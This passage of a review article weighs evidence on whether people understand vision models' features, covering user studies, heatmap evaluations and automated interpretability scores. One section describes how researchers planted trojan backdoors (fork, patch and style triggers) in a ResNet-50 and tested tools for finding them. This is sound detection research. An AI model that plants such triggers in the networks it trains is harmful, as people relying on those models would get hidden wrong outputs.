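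Wang and colleagues then trained a new detector on smoothed images. It reached 98.57%, and its heatmaps marked odd teeth, asymmetrical earrings and similar faults. In a survey of 84 people, 82% mostly preferred these heatmaps because they were closer to their own idea of why an image was fake. Most also felt they had become better at spotting fakes, but the researchers did not test this. The new heatmaps explain a different detector, which cannot use the invisible cue, so the original remains as hard to understand as before.

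In other cases, it is unclear whether people cannot see a cue or just don't know about it. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021) describes a network trained on 84,743 photographs of the back of the eye. The network identified the patient's sex correctly in 86.5% of test photographs from the same collection and 78.6% of those from a hospital. Clinicians knew of no difference between male and female retinas in such photographs, and *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025) cites evidence that ophthalmologists cannot do the task better than chance.

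In the hospital photographs, the network was right for 85.4% of healthy eyes but only 69.4% of eyes with disease in the fovea, the area of sharpest vision. The network probably uses the fovea, but nobody knows what it responds to there. If someone identified the feature, a doctor might learn to see it, unless the human eye cannot resolve it.

No one knows how many of the features in the 2026 study depend on detail that people cannot see. Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models may have developed "superhuman" features, which are useful for the task but which people cannot readily make sense of, though they did not test this. Smoothing the photographs and checking which features stop responding would be a simple first test that needs no participants.

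### Patterns without a word

People may see a pattern clearly and still have no word for it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that this is a general obstacle and that people need new words for what models have learned. Their premise is that models and people divide up the world differently, so an existing word misleads because it brings its human meaning with it. Researchers who call a unit a "sentiment neuron" will tend to assume that it tracks what people mean by sentiment. A new word reminds them that the match is only partial and still has to be investigated.

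A complete account of a network's arithmetic is too detailed to be a useful explanation, and a summary of its behaviour is too coarse. Words that survive in a language tend to lie in between, specific enough to be informative and general enough to be used often. They can also be combined, as "house" is in "houseboat" and "courthouse".

One reply is that existing words are enough, because we can always combine them into a longer description. The bump feature described earlier has no name, but "a regular grid of small bumps" describes it well. Hewitt and colleagues grant that such a description may exist for any concept, but think that repeating it each time would make communication slow and awkward. This argument supports new words only as a convenience, whereas the paper's title suggests that understanding is impossible without them.

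Hewitt and colleagues expect systems that outperform people to depart from human concepts, since these systems must know something that people do not. This conflicts with another reply, that models will come to share human concepts as they grow. The results for the six vision transformers fit Hewitt and colleagues' expectation in one respect, because the foundation models' features were no easier to understand than those of older supervised models.

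Evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts comes from chess. Researchers extracted unfamiliar concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any human, and taught them to four grandmasters. This is evidence that such concepts can be taught, but it does not show that naming them made a difference. The grandmasters were also among the best players in the world, so the result may not carry over to ordinary users of an image model.

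Hewitt and colleagues tested new words only on language models. They added each word to a model's vocabulary and trained only that word's vector. One word made the model give more varied answers, and another stood for what the model itself rates as a good answer. Asking for an extremely good answer in this sense raised the model's average rating of its own answers to 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 when it was asked for an extremely "not good" one. These words let people control a model, but the experiments did not test whether anyone understood what the model rates as good.

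The main objection is that a new word is useless until someone can apply it. Calling a DINOv2 feature "blick" explains nothing to a person who can't tell which new photographs contain a blick. Hewitt and colleagues accept that being able to refer to a concept is different from understanding it. They add that the concept has to be one the learner could grasp with help. A brightness pattern that people can't see doesn't meet this condition, whatever they call it.

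A follow-up experiment makes the objection more concrete. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained a new word that made the language model Gemma answer in a single sentence. They then asked Gemma for synonyms, and one it gave was "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" shortened Gemma's answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8 on average, and also shortened those of a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both models therefore responded to "lack" as a request for brevity, a meaning English speakers would be unlikely to guess.

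The same experiment weakens the case for new words. Gemma also wrote longer descriptions, in ordinary English, of seven new words. When these descriptions replaced the new words, they achieved 83% of the intended change in the answers on average, compared with 92% for the new words. But people had defined all seven concepts in advance, for example as "short text" or "flattery", so English already had words for them. The test would be more informative with concepts that came from the model.

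The clicking task requires no words, so it can help distinguish image features that people lack words for from those whose pattern they don't grasp. People described DINOv2's and SigLIP's features badly, but these two models also had the lowest scores for locating features, so new words alone would probably not help much. New words are more likely to help with DINOv3. People located its features much more accurately than DINOv2's but described them no better (0.260 against 0.259), as one would expect if some of its features are easy to recognise but hard to put into words.

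## Do explanations help people do anything with the model?

People usually try to locate or name a feature because they want to find out why a model makes mistakes, learn from a model that does better than they do, or decide when to rely on its answer. They might succeed with only a rough idea of what the model responds to, or fail despite a good idea of it, so researchers have also tested whether explanations help with these practical tasks. The main experiments used models with a definite output, such as a class or an age, so they are only indirect evidence about encoders like DINOv3.

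### Learning to anticipate a classifier

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested whether heatmaps help people anticipate a classifier's decisions in three situations modelled on practical problems:

- **Finding a bias.** A classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass, instead of by the animal.
- **Learning a strategy.** A classifier distinguished the leaves of two plant families that people cannot tell apart by shape. It relied on finer details such as the veins or the edge of the leaf.
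- **Understanding errors.** A standard ResNet-50 often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

Participants studied five images with the classifier's answers and, in most groups, a heatmap for each image. They then predicted the classifier's answers for seven new images without heatmaps. They did this three times. Testing without heatmaps matters because a heatmap can give away the answer without teaching anyone how the classifier works. In the dog and fox scenarios, the classifier misclassified half of the images, so anyone who simply named the animal shown would score 50%.

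The measure of usefulness compares people who studied *K* images with heatmaps and people who studied them without:

Utility-K = accuracy with heatmaps / accuracy without heatmaps

After five dog pictures, for example, people who had seen heatmaps from a method called Grad-CAM were right 77.6% of the time, compared with 55.7% for people without heatmaps, a ratio of 1.39. The overall score combines the results after 5, 10 and 15 images. The researchers recruited 1,150 people online and analysed the answers of 723, about 30 per group. One group in each scenario saw an uninformative map that marked conspicuous parts of the picture without using the classifier. An asterisk marks a significant improvement over no heatmap.

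| Heatmap | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Saliency (plain gradients) | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Uninformative map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Heatmaps can help people predict a classifier's answers. By the last session on dogs, people who had learned from Grad-CAM correctly predicted 84.1% of the classifier's answers, compared with 62.9% for those without heatmaps. But SmoothGrad was the only method that helped significantly in two scenarios, and plain gradients tied for worst on dogs and for best on leaves. Colin and colleagues suggest that coarse maps suit a coarse cue such as snow, while fine-grained maps suit a fine cue such as leaf veins. This doesn't help someone choose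 a method if they don't yet know what the classifier relies on.

No heatmap helped with the foxes. The researchers attribute this to heatmaps showing which parts of an image the classifier uses, but not which features of those parts matter. To support this, they measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes look. The similarity was between 0.378 and 0.41 for the foxes and lower for most methods on the dogs and leaves. They infer that heatmaps may stop being useful above a certain similarity. But in their data, Integrated Gradients had a similarity of 0.411 on the leaves, higher than any method on the foxes, and still helped significantly.

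A later result also casts doubt on this explanation. *CRAFT* (2022) introduces a method that breaks a classifier's activations into concepts and shows image crops for each one, so people can see some of what the classifier responds to, as well as where. In the same three scenarios, CRAFT did better than every heatmap method on dogs and leaves, but on foxes no method helped people do better than the group without explanations. Perhaps the crops of fox ears and fur were too alike for people to see the difference, or perhaps the classifier's mistakes follow no rule that anyone could learn from 15 pictures.

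### Finding a planted fault

Suppose someone studies the fox heatmaps and concludes that the classifier makes mistakes because of the ears. They can't look up whether this is true, because nobody designed the classifier's rules. The experimenters in the dog scenario had a better idea of the answer because they had chosen biased training images. Experimenters can be surer still if they plant a specific fault. They decide which pattern should cause which mistake, confirm that it does, and then test whether an explanation helps people find that pattern.

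In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 such faults, called trojans, in a ResNet-50. For one, they relabelled some training photographs that contained forks as "cicada", and the network learned to associate forks with cicadas. The trigger was an everyday object like this for four of the trojans, a small patch pasted into the picture (such as a smiley emoji) for another four, and a visual style applied to the whole picture (such as jellybeans or wood grain) for the rest. Each trojan required changes to only one training image in 1,500 or 3,000, and the network's accuracy on ordinary images fell by 2.9 percentage points. A test set would reveal such a fault only if it contained the trigger.

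The patches produced the intended mistake in 92% to 98% of test images, and the objects did so in 31% to 43%. The experimenters therefore know that a fork makes "cicada" more likely. Ordinary models come with no such ground truth. But the experimenters don't know exactly what the network learned from the forks. It may respond to any thin metal prongs. If so, an explanation that showed a rake would be more accurate than the official answer, which is a fork.

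Casper and colleagues measured how well 16 heatmap methods highlighted a trigger patch in pictures that already contained it. Only occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time, consistently did better than an edge detector. The test involved no participants, and a person might notice the patch in a heatmap that scored badly. But the task was also easier than searching for an unknown fault, because someone doing that would not have a picture of the trigger.

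A trojan is a fault planted in a network so that a particular trigger in an image makes the network give a wrong label. One study compared nine methods for finding images or patches that push the network towards that label. Some were versions of feature visualization, and one searched real photographs for patches with suitable embeddings. Ten groups of 100 online participants saw ten pictures per trojan and had to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

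With the best method, people gave the right answer 49% of the time. Assuming that everyone who failed to recognise the trigger guessed, people recognised it in about 42% of cases. No method worked for the style trojans. Combining the pictures from all nine methods gave the best overall result, though not by a significant margin.

Pictures of single units helped people less than pictures made for the faulty label's own output. For each trojan, the researchers visualized the ten units in the second-to-last layer that did most to raise that label's score. They think these pictures helped less because a trigger usually affects a pattern of activity across several units, and because the ten pictures also show many things unrelated to the fault.

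Results improved quickly once other teams worked on the problem. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that one entry beat the 49% record on the same trojans, although style trojans were still hard to identify. The network also contained four trojans whose triggers the organisers had kept secret: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Two of the five teams identified all four.

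Both teams that found every secret trigger used methods that compare the altered network with an unaltered one. That is a sensible way to find a planted fault, but someone inspecting an ordinary model has no fault-free copy. The task was also easier than real debugging in other ways. The people using the methods knew which of the 1,000 labels to investigate, and survey participants knew that one of eight options was right. Casper and colleagues add that networks learn trojans unusually strongly, so ordinary faults may be harder to find. They also warn against dismissing a tool because it fails on 12 artificial faults.

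### Seeing a fault and not minding it

Even an explanation that reveals a model's fault helps only if people see that fault as a problem. In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) showed 59 people photographs of trespassers near railway tracks and a simulated AI's verdict on whether each situation was dangerous. To explain each verdict, they showed five more photographs that were supposedly similar in the features the AI had used. If all five had the same background as the original, the AI seemed to be relying on the background, which has nothing to do with danger.

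Participants rated how well the AI had done its job on a scale from 0 to 100. They gave it 60.1 when the explaining photographs kept the person's distance from the tracks constant and 48.5 when the distance varied, so they noticed what the photographs had in common and used it. Their ratings did not differ significantly between a constant background (55.0) and a varied one (53.6). They should have rated the AI higher when the background varied, but only five people did so by at least five points. Fourteen preferred a constant background by that margin, and forty had no clear preference.

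An instruction video had told participants that explaining images can be too similar to the original, and that this raises doubts about whether the AI would cope with other images. Some participants may still not have noticed the backgrounds, since all the photographs came from one test facility and differed only superficially. Others may have noticed them but thought they were unimportant. We can't tell these cases apart because Müller and Klausing asked participants to rate the AI, not to list what it relied on.

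### Explanations for professionals

Most participants so far were lay people with no use for the model, and tests in real work are rarer. Furby et al. (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, looked for earlier studies that had tested classifiers based on named concepts in real-world tasks and found none.

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar to estimate the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image of its head. Each participant judged 65 images in each of three stages, at least a day apart, first alone, then with the model's estimate, and finally with the estimate and an explanation. The explanation used heatmaps to mark parts of training images that the model had found similar to parts of the new image. For example,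 it could support an estimate of about 30 weeks by showing similarities to a 30-week fetus in the training images.

| Information available | Average error |
|---|---|
| Image only | 23.5 days |
| Image and model's estimate | 15.7 days |
| Image, estimate and explanation | 14.3 days |

The estimate helped significantly, but the further gain from the explanation could easily be due to chance (p = 0.6). The model alone had an average error of 9.4 days, so on average participants would have done better by copying it. This limits what we can learn from the study about explanations, because one of their main purposes is to help people notice when a model is wrong, and that matters less when the model is usually much more accurate than its user. The researchers did measure how often participants moved towards the model's estimate when it was better than their own first estimate and held back when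 it was worse. They did so 65.8% of the time without explanations and 69.2% of the time with them, which was also not a significant change.

Individual results varied widely around the average. With explanations, the error fell by 0.2 to 7.1 days for six participants and rose by 0.4 to 4.6 days for the other four. One participant, whose error fell by 7.1 days, said that seeing which area the model used had improved their trust and understanding. Another, whose error rose by 4.4 days, lost interest in the model because of the explanations and stopped looking at its estimates. Age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit.

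Sonographers normally take measurements, such as the circumference of the head, and compare them with a growth chart. Explanations based on visual resemblance don't fit this way of working, and none of the participants had used heatmaps on images before. One found it confusing that the model relied on an area where, in their view, nothing was visible to the naked eye. Nicolson concludes in his doctoral thesis, *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging* (2024), that explanations can lower trust and performance if they don't match how users make decisions.

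The published paper more cautiously presents the mismatch as a hypothesis, which fits the data better. Agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" rose from 2.5 to 3.1 on a five-point scale, but with ten people this was not significant (p = 0.084). The evidence for a mismatch comes from participants' comments, since the study did not vary how well the explanations matched anyone's reasoning. The study also had no group that saw the estimates twice without explanations, so some of the individual gains and losses may be ordinary variation between sessions. Participants became less willing to use such algorithms in their own practice over the whole study (from 4.3 to 3.5, p = 0.046), but that could also be a reaction to the model's estimates.

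Other clinical studies have also had mixed results. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* cites a systematic review in which explanations raised clinicians' trust when they were clear and relevant, but had no effect or lowered it when they were confusing or poorly suited to the task. More trust is not always better. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviews 57 studies and counts 11 in which clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence. In three of those 11, some clinicians still relied on the AI too much.

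### What researchers test and what practitioners report

Few papers on explanations include experiments with people. In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 617 explainability papers from ICML and two similar conferences. They used a language model to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, 56% reported tests of faithfulness and 11% included a user study. About 76% claimed to demonstrate a practical effect, such as finding a fault in a model. At least 65% therefore claimed a practical effect without a user study, although some effects, such as higher accuracy after a repair, can be shown without participants.

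These percentages are approximate. The researchers checked 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them, but with so few checks, the true agreement rate could be as low as about 70%. However, whether a paper has a user study is probably one of the easier questions for the model to answer, and the share of papers with one was between 9% and 11% at every conference and in every year they examined. In a smaller check on a computer vision conference, it was 19%. The survey left out human-computer interaction conferences, where user studies are more common.

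Moshkovitz and colleagues also questioned 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation tools on a recent project, not necessarily with image models. Of these, 26 (76.5%) said the tools had helped them significantly or moderately, and 15 (44.1%) said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. At least seven people must therefore have said both.

This need not be a contradiction, because a developer whose heatmap highlights the snow behind a wolf can test the classifier on a wolf on grass without separately judging the heatmap's quality. About half of respondents (52.9%) were using explanations to debug or improve a model, where such checks are often possible.

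But 58.8% of respondents wanted to increase trust in a model, and a wrong explanation can do that as well as a right one. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025), a study of charts that explain biased models, found that people trusted a model more when the chart made its bias less noticeable, even though the bias was unchanged. Five of the 34 survey respondents assumed, without testing, that their explanations were correct because they matched their expectations. People who judge explanations this way will find them most helpful when they confirm what those people already believed.

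The sonographers' results give some reason to take people's reports seriously. The more strongly a sonographer agreed that the explanations helped, the more their error tended to fall (the correlation between agreement and change in error was −0.74). Nicolson and colleagues point out that earlier studies found that people's reports were a poor guide to how explanations affected their decisions. The sonographers gave their opinions after making 65 estimates on one well-defined task, whereas the survey asked people to look back on projects of many kinds.

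The survey is too small to give precise figures. Even if the 34 respondents were a random sample, the true share who found explanations helpful could be from about 60% to 88%, and the share who could not check the explanations' quality from about 29% to 61%. The sample was not random, and Moshkovitz and colleagues note that people with good experiences may have been more inclined to take part. Also, 24 respondents worked at universities and only six in industry, so the results describe researchers better than they describe the engineers or doctors who might depend on explanations at work.

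### Should researchers keep developing new methods?

Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that the field should have decided what its methods are for, and how to tell whether they work, before producing them. They want researchers to put definitions, evaluation and practical use first. They don't ask for a halt to new methods, and they exempt research that studies the inside of networks purely to understand them. Their criticism therefore applies to a sparse autoencoder offered to doctors as an aid, but not to one that a scientist uses to study DINOv2.

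They answer three objections. One is that existing methods are too flawed to be worth building a theory on, so researchers should discard them and try others. They reply that the foundations they have in mind are goals and tests for any future method, not theorems about current ones. This answers the objection, since researchers also need some test to decide which methods to discard.

Another objection is that new methods help practitioners now, while foundational work may take years. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that clear principles could lead to larger and more lasting advances than a series of small improvements, but they offer no evidence for this prediction. Their own survey gives the objection some support, because most respondents said their existing tools were helpful.

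They also reject the remaining objection, that explainability could develop through practice before theory, as deep learning did. Deep learning had a clear signal of progress, they reply, because everyone could see whether a network's predictions had become more accurate. Explainability has no comparable measure, so researchers may produce a hundred new heatmap methods without learning which to use. The practitioners' answers illustrate this. Those who used heatmaps and similar methods named 16 different ones, and respondents more often chose a method because it was easy to implement (52.9%) or popular (47.1%) than because rigorous research supported it (29.4%).

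One such signal might be the share of people who identify a planted trojan's trigger. Once researchers had this number to improve, a new method beat the record within about a year. Moshkovitz and colleagues would recommend this order, in which the test comes first and better methods follow. But a method that does best on 12 trojans in one network may not help anyone find an ordinary fault.

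## Can a computer score replace asking people?

Asking people about every feature of an encoder takes too long and costs too much. In a 2026 survey by Chiaburu and colleagues, participants needed 25 minutes on average to judge two features. At that pace, one person would need about 2,560 hours to judge a dictionary of 12,288 features, the size used in that study. Zimmermann and colleagues put the cost of the nine-model comparison, which covered only 767 units, at $12,000 or more. They estimate that covering every unit of 835 models would cost over a billion dollars.

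A score that a computer can calculate would remove this limit, and researchers could then train networks to increase the score. But the score has to be high for features that people understand and low for features that they don't, and only experiments with people can show whether it is.

### Automating the forced-choice task

In 2024, Zimmermann and colleagues replaced the participant in the forced-choice task with DreamSim, a network fine-tuned on people's judgements of how similar two images are. DreamSim compares the two new images with the reference images. Let s(q, E) be the average similarity between a new image *q* and a set of reference images *E*. A plus sign marks strongly activating images and a minus sign marks weakly activating ones. The evidence for the right answer is then

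D = [s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁺)] + [s(q⁻, E⁻) − s(q⁺, E⁻)]

A formula turns *D* into the probability of a correct choice, which is 0.5 when *D* is 0 and approaches 1 as *D* grows. The average probability over 20 trials is the unit's machine interpretability score. The formula in the paper multiplies *D* by 0.16, which would limit scores to 0.65 because *D* cannot exceed 4. The reported scores go up to 0.99, so the program presumably divides *D* by 0.16 instead. If so, a *D* of 0.3 gives a probability of 0.87.

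The researchers fitted only this constant to human data, using 5% of the units that people had judged. Across the nine models, some of them tested under several conditions, the machine score correlated with people's accuracy at 0.98. Across individual units, the correlation was 0.80. Each unit's human score comes from only about 30 responses, and the resulting random variation alone would limit the correlation to about 0.82.

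They also made predictions before collecting any answers. In GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, they picked the 42 untested units with the highest machine scores and the 42 with the lowest, and 236 people judged them. People did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones. The correlation between machine scores and people's performance was 0.85, although choosing only extreme units tends to raise it.

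The machine score is therefore a good substitute for people in this task, but it shares the task's weaknesses. The second bracket in the formula measures the elimination shortcut, since it is positive whenever the weakly activating new image resembles the weakly activating references, even if the strongly activating references contain no information. Colin and colleagues found that people score above chance in that situation, and DreamSim probably would too. Reporting the two brackets separately would show how much of a unit's score comes from elimination.

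A unit may also score highly only because it does something simple. A ResNet-50 with random weights scored above chance, apparently because many of its units respond to colour. After one pass through the training images, its average score rose to about 0.93, above the averages of all 835 finished models (roughly 0.80 to 0.91). It then fell as the network became more accurate. Zimmermann and colleagues suspect that the network first learns easy features such as colours and later replaces them with more complex ones. If so, training a network to maximise this score could make it easier to predict by making it worse at recognising anything but easy features.

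### Measuring how alike the images are

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, proposed a score that doesn't imitate any task for people. Their monosemanticity score measures how similar the images are that activate a feature. A separate encoder, such as DINOv2, acts as the judge and supplies the cosine similarity *s* of every pair of images. The score is the average similarity, with more weight on pairs in which both images activate the feature strongly:

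MS = Σ aₙ aₘ sₙₘ / Σ aₙ aₘ

The sums run over all pairs of different images, and aₙ is the feature's activation on image *n*, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose two koala photographs have activations of 1 and 0.8 and a similarity of 0.9, while a truck has an activation of 0.1 and a similarity of 0.1 to each koala. The score is 0.75, because the truck's low activation gives its pairs little weight.

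This score follows the paper's description in words. The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight, so a feature active on 1% of images could never score above 0.0001. The paper's tables contain scores of 1.00, so the researchers must have used the weighted average.

In a comparison of the score with human judgement, 71 people saw the top 16 images of two features side by side, for 1,000 pairs of features, and chose the set that "looks more similar and focused on the same thing". The majority answer matched the score in 79.0% of cases. Agreement was 55.7% when the two features' scores differed by less than 0.1 and 93.5% when they differed by more than 0.8.

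The participants judged likeness and did not have to predict anything. Sixteen pictures of koalas look alike whether the feature responds to the ears, the fur or the whole animal. The score can also be too low. The images for the hypothetical feature that responds to grids of small bumps would include corn cobs, toy bricks and bubble wrap. DINOv2 would probably represent these very differently, although a person could learn what they have in common.

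Scores from different judges are not comparable either. For the original units of a CLIP model, the average score was 0.01 with DINOv2 as the judge and 0.48 with another CLIP model.

Klotz and colleagues tested whether the score distinguishes a trained SAE from a meaningless one. They averaged it over all dictionary entries, though they acknowledge it was not designed for this. The average changed little when they replaced the trained SAE with an untrained one or with random activations.

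Two proposed alternatives passed the same check. The first measures how well groups of entries match attributes that people have annotated. The second uses pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute. For example, if an image generator changes a bird's plain breast to a spotted one, the entries matched to "spotted" should switch on and those matched to "plain" should switch off. The second score fell to almost zero for untrained SAEs. Both measures reuse people's earlier annotations, so they need no new participants but can't assess a feature that nobody has annotated.

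### Having a language model explain and predict

A score closer to simulatability has a language model take the person's place twice, first to explain a feature and then to predict its activations. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), OpenAI introduced this autointerpretability score in 2023 for units in language models, and the research group EleutherAI later made a version about 150 times cheaper. Chiaburu and colleagues adapted it to images in five steps:

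1. They train an SAE on an encoder's patch vectors.
2. They divide each photograph into a 4-by-4 grid, and a captioning model, LLaVA 1.5, describes the textures, shapes and colours in each of the 16 squares.
3. For one feature, they take the ten photographs with the highest average activation. A language model from Google's Gemma family receives the captions and activations for five of them, on a scale from 0 to 10, and writes a one-sentence explanation.
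4. Gemma then receives this sentence and the captions, without the activations, for the other five photographs and five random ones. It predicts the activation of each of the 160 squares.
5. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted activations *p* and the true ones *t*:

r = Σ (p − p̄)(t − t̄) / √[ Σ (p − p̄)² · Σ (t − t̄)² ]

A bar marks an average. The score is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the true values and 0 if there is no linear relation.

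One feature of DINOv2 shows how this works. Gemma's explanation was that it responds to green vegetation, specifically the textures, veins and shapes of leaves, grass and plants. These are six of the 160 predictions, with parts of the captions where the paper prints them:

| Square | Predicted activation | True activation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (tall green grass) | 9 | 5 |
| 1 | 8 | 5 |
| 2 (a brown and white bird) | 4 | 4 |
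| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 155 | 0 | 1 |
| 159 (calm water) | 0 | 2 |

The correlation is 0.91 for these six squares and 0.76 for all 160. Gemma predicted almost twice the true activation for the grass, but this does not lower the correlation, which does not depend on the scale of the predictions. A person who made the same error would expect far too strong a response.

The explanation is also doubtful. One of the squares Gemma was shown when writing it contained blue sky and clouds and had an activation of 6, as high as a square with a leaf and higher than one with a patch of grass. The feature may respond more generally to the background around birds. An explanation that names the wrong property can still score well, because half of the test photographs are random and the wrong property may be enough to separate them from the top photographs. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) warns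 that shortcuts in the structure of the test data can inflate scores of this kind for language models.

### High reconstruction, low scores

Chiaburu and colleagues combined three types of SAE with three encoders (DINOv2, SigLIP and an ordinary vision transformer) and three image collections, giving 27 combinations. They scored 200 features in each, chosen from those with the highest average activation. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in the patch vectors that the SAE reproduces, and each range covers nine combinations.

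| SAE type | Active entries per patch | R² | Autointerpretability | Monosemanticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | about 6,150 | 0.93–0.99 | 0.15–0.35 | 0.003–0.106 |
| TopK | about 2,400 | 0.90–0.99 | 0.02–0.16 | 0.002–0.058 |
| MP | 100 | 0.89–0.99 | 0.28–0.43 | 0.0004–0.015 |

MP stands for matching pursuit, the method from *From Flat to Hierarchical* that chooses entries one at a time. All 27 SAEs reproduced the vectors well, but the highest average autointerpretability score was 0.433. Which SAEs were better also depended on the measure. Only three pairs of measures had a correlation stronger than 0.6, and two of those correlations were in the opposite direction from what the theory behind SAEs predicts. The autointerpretability and monosemanticity scores were not strongly related to each other or to any other measure. The researchers conclude that no single measure can establish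 whether an SAE is interpretable.

Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a good autointerpretability score. But the experiment is limited evidence about SAEs in general, because two of the three types were hardly sparse. The encoders' vectors have 384 or 768 numbers, and a code with thousands of active entries can easily reproduce such a vector without finding meaningful features. The SAEs described earlier used between eight and 96 active entries. MP, the only type close to that range, had the highest autointerpretability score in six of the nine settings.

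The vanilla SAEs may also have learned very little. The largest overlap between any two directions in a dictionary was 0.3146 for all three DINOv2 dictionaries and 0.2111 for all six others, although the dictionaries were trained on different images. Random directions in spaces of these sizes would overlap by about that much. The most likely explanation is that training barely moved the directions from a shared random start. If so, nearly random directions were enough for scores of up to 0.35, unless training changed the encoding step more than it changed the directions.

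The disagreement between the two interpretability scores is doubtful for another reason. Chiaburu and colleagues give the monosemanticity formula in its printed form, which divides by the number of pairs. If their program follows it, the score mainly reflects how often a feature is active. This would explain why their scores are so low and why MP, with the fewest active entries, has the lowest. Chiaburu and colleagues attribute the low scores to training on patches instead of whole images.

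They also used a different judge for each encoder. SigLIP judged the ordinary vision transformer, and DINOv2 judged SigLIP. The vision transformer had the highest monosemanticity scores and SigLIP the lowest, as expected if DINOv2 gives much lower similarities than an image-text model. A fair test would use the weighted average and one judge throughout. It would also compare the scores feature by feature, because two measures can identify the same features as clear even if their averages over whole SAEs differ.

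### Does the score measure what people understand?

Chiaburu and colleagues compared Gemma with people on two features of an MP SAE for DINOv2, one for tree branches and one for water. They kept the 16 of 21 participants who had given a reasonably specific explanation of at least one feature. These participants saw five photographs with the activation written on each square, described the feature, and then rated every square of ten new photographs as low, medium or high.

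| Feature | Gemma's score | Participants' average score |
|---|---|---|
| Branches | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Water | 0.88 | 0.63 |

The researchers then calculated a separate score for each photograph. The feature was completely inactive on six of the 20, so no correlation could be computed for those. Across the other 14, Gemma's scores correlated with the participants' at 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87, so the true agreement could be very weak or very strong.

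A larger sample of photographs would narrow this interval, but the main problem is that the 14 photographs come from only two features. The correlation shows that Gemma and people tend to find the same photographs difficult. The autointerpretability score is meant to show which *features* people understand, and two features allow only one comparison. Both features were also easy to name, and neither had a low score, so the survey can't show whether people would fail where Gemma fails. Removing participants with vague explanations also excluded some people who had not understood.

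Chiaburu and colleagues regard Gemma's higher scores as support for the method. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes computed measures of how clear and how similar features are. It also reports that these measures often did better than the participants in its user studies, and suggests that such measures can be more reliable than people. That is an advantage when the question has a known answer, such as which square activates a feature more. But if the aim is to find out what people understand, a score higher than theirs overstates their understanding. One could correct for a constant gap, but the gap was 0.15 for branches and 0.25 for water, and nobody knows how large it is for less obvious features.

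A person may therefore not understand a feature that a language model can simulate. A high score shows that one sentence contained enough information for Gemma to predict activations from captions. Gemma can do this partly by matching the word "water" in the explanation with "water" in a caption, whereas a person has to recognise the pattern in a picture. Gemma also both wrote and read the explanation, so it could in principle use a word in a way that people would not, as it did with "lack". This is unlikely for an explanation such as "ripples on water surfaces", which most people could probably use. The survey did not test whether people can use Gemma's explanations, because participants worked from their own. Giving people Gemma's sentence and asking them to rate new photographs would test this directly.

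A low score is even harder to interpret. Chiaburu and colleagues note that the captions discard visual information, and they accept that a low score may not be due to the feature. If LLaVA describes a piece of a corn cob as "yellow corn", Gemma can't tell from the caption that the feature responds to bumps. The captions do carry some information, since shuffling them reduced the score in one setting from 0.35 to −0.01. Larger language models hardly helped. Versions of Gemma 4 with 4, 12 and 26 billion weights scored 0.33, 0.35 and 0.33, so the limit probably lies in the captions or the features. The researchers note that newer vision-language models could process the images directly, without captions.

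Even without captions, the explanation would have to fit into a sentence. A score based on sentences would miss any cases where people know where a feature is active but cannot describe it. The clicking experiment by Colin and colleagues suggests that this happens with DINOv3.

AI models can also stand in for people as raters. In a blinded pilot study in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), four people and two AI models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash-lite, rated synthetic pictures for 100 SAE features. The people and both models gave the same method the highest scores for clarity. This agreement may be enough for choosing between methods of making pictures, but the raters did not have to predict a feature's response, and pictures that look clear can still mislead.

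### Scores for heatmaps

Researchers also use computer scores to compare heatmaps, usually for faithfulness, which is how closely a heatmap matches what the model computes. Two common scores, Deletion and Insertion, change pixels in the heatmap's order of importance, starting with the most important. Deletion replaces the pixels and measures how quickly the model's score for a class falls. Insertion starts from an image with no original pixels, adds them back and measures how quickly the model's score rises. Both need a baseline to fill in for missing pixels, such as black, an average colour or noise.

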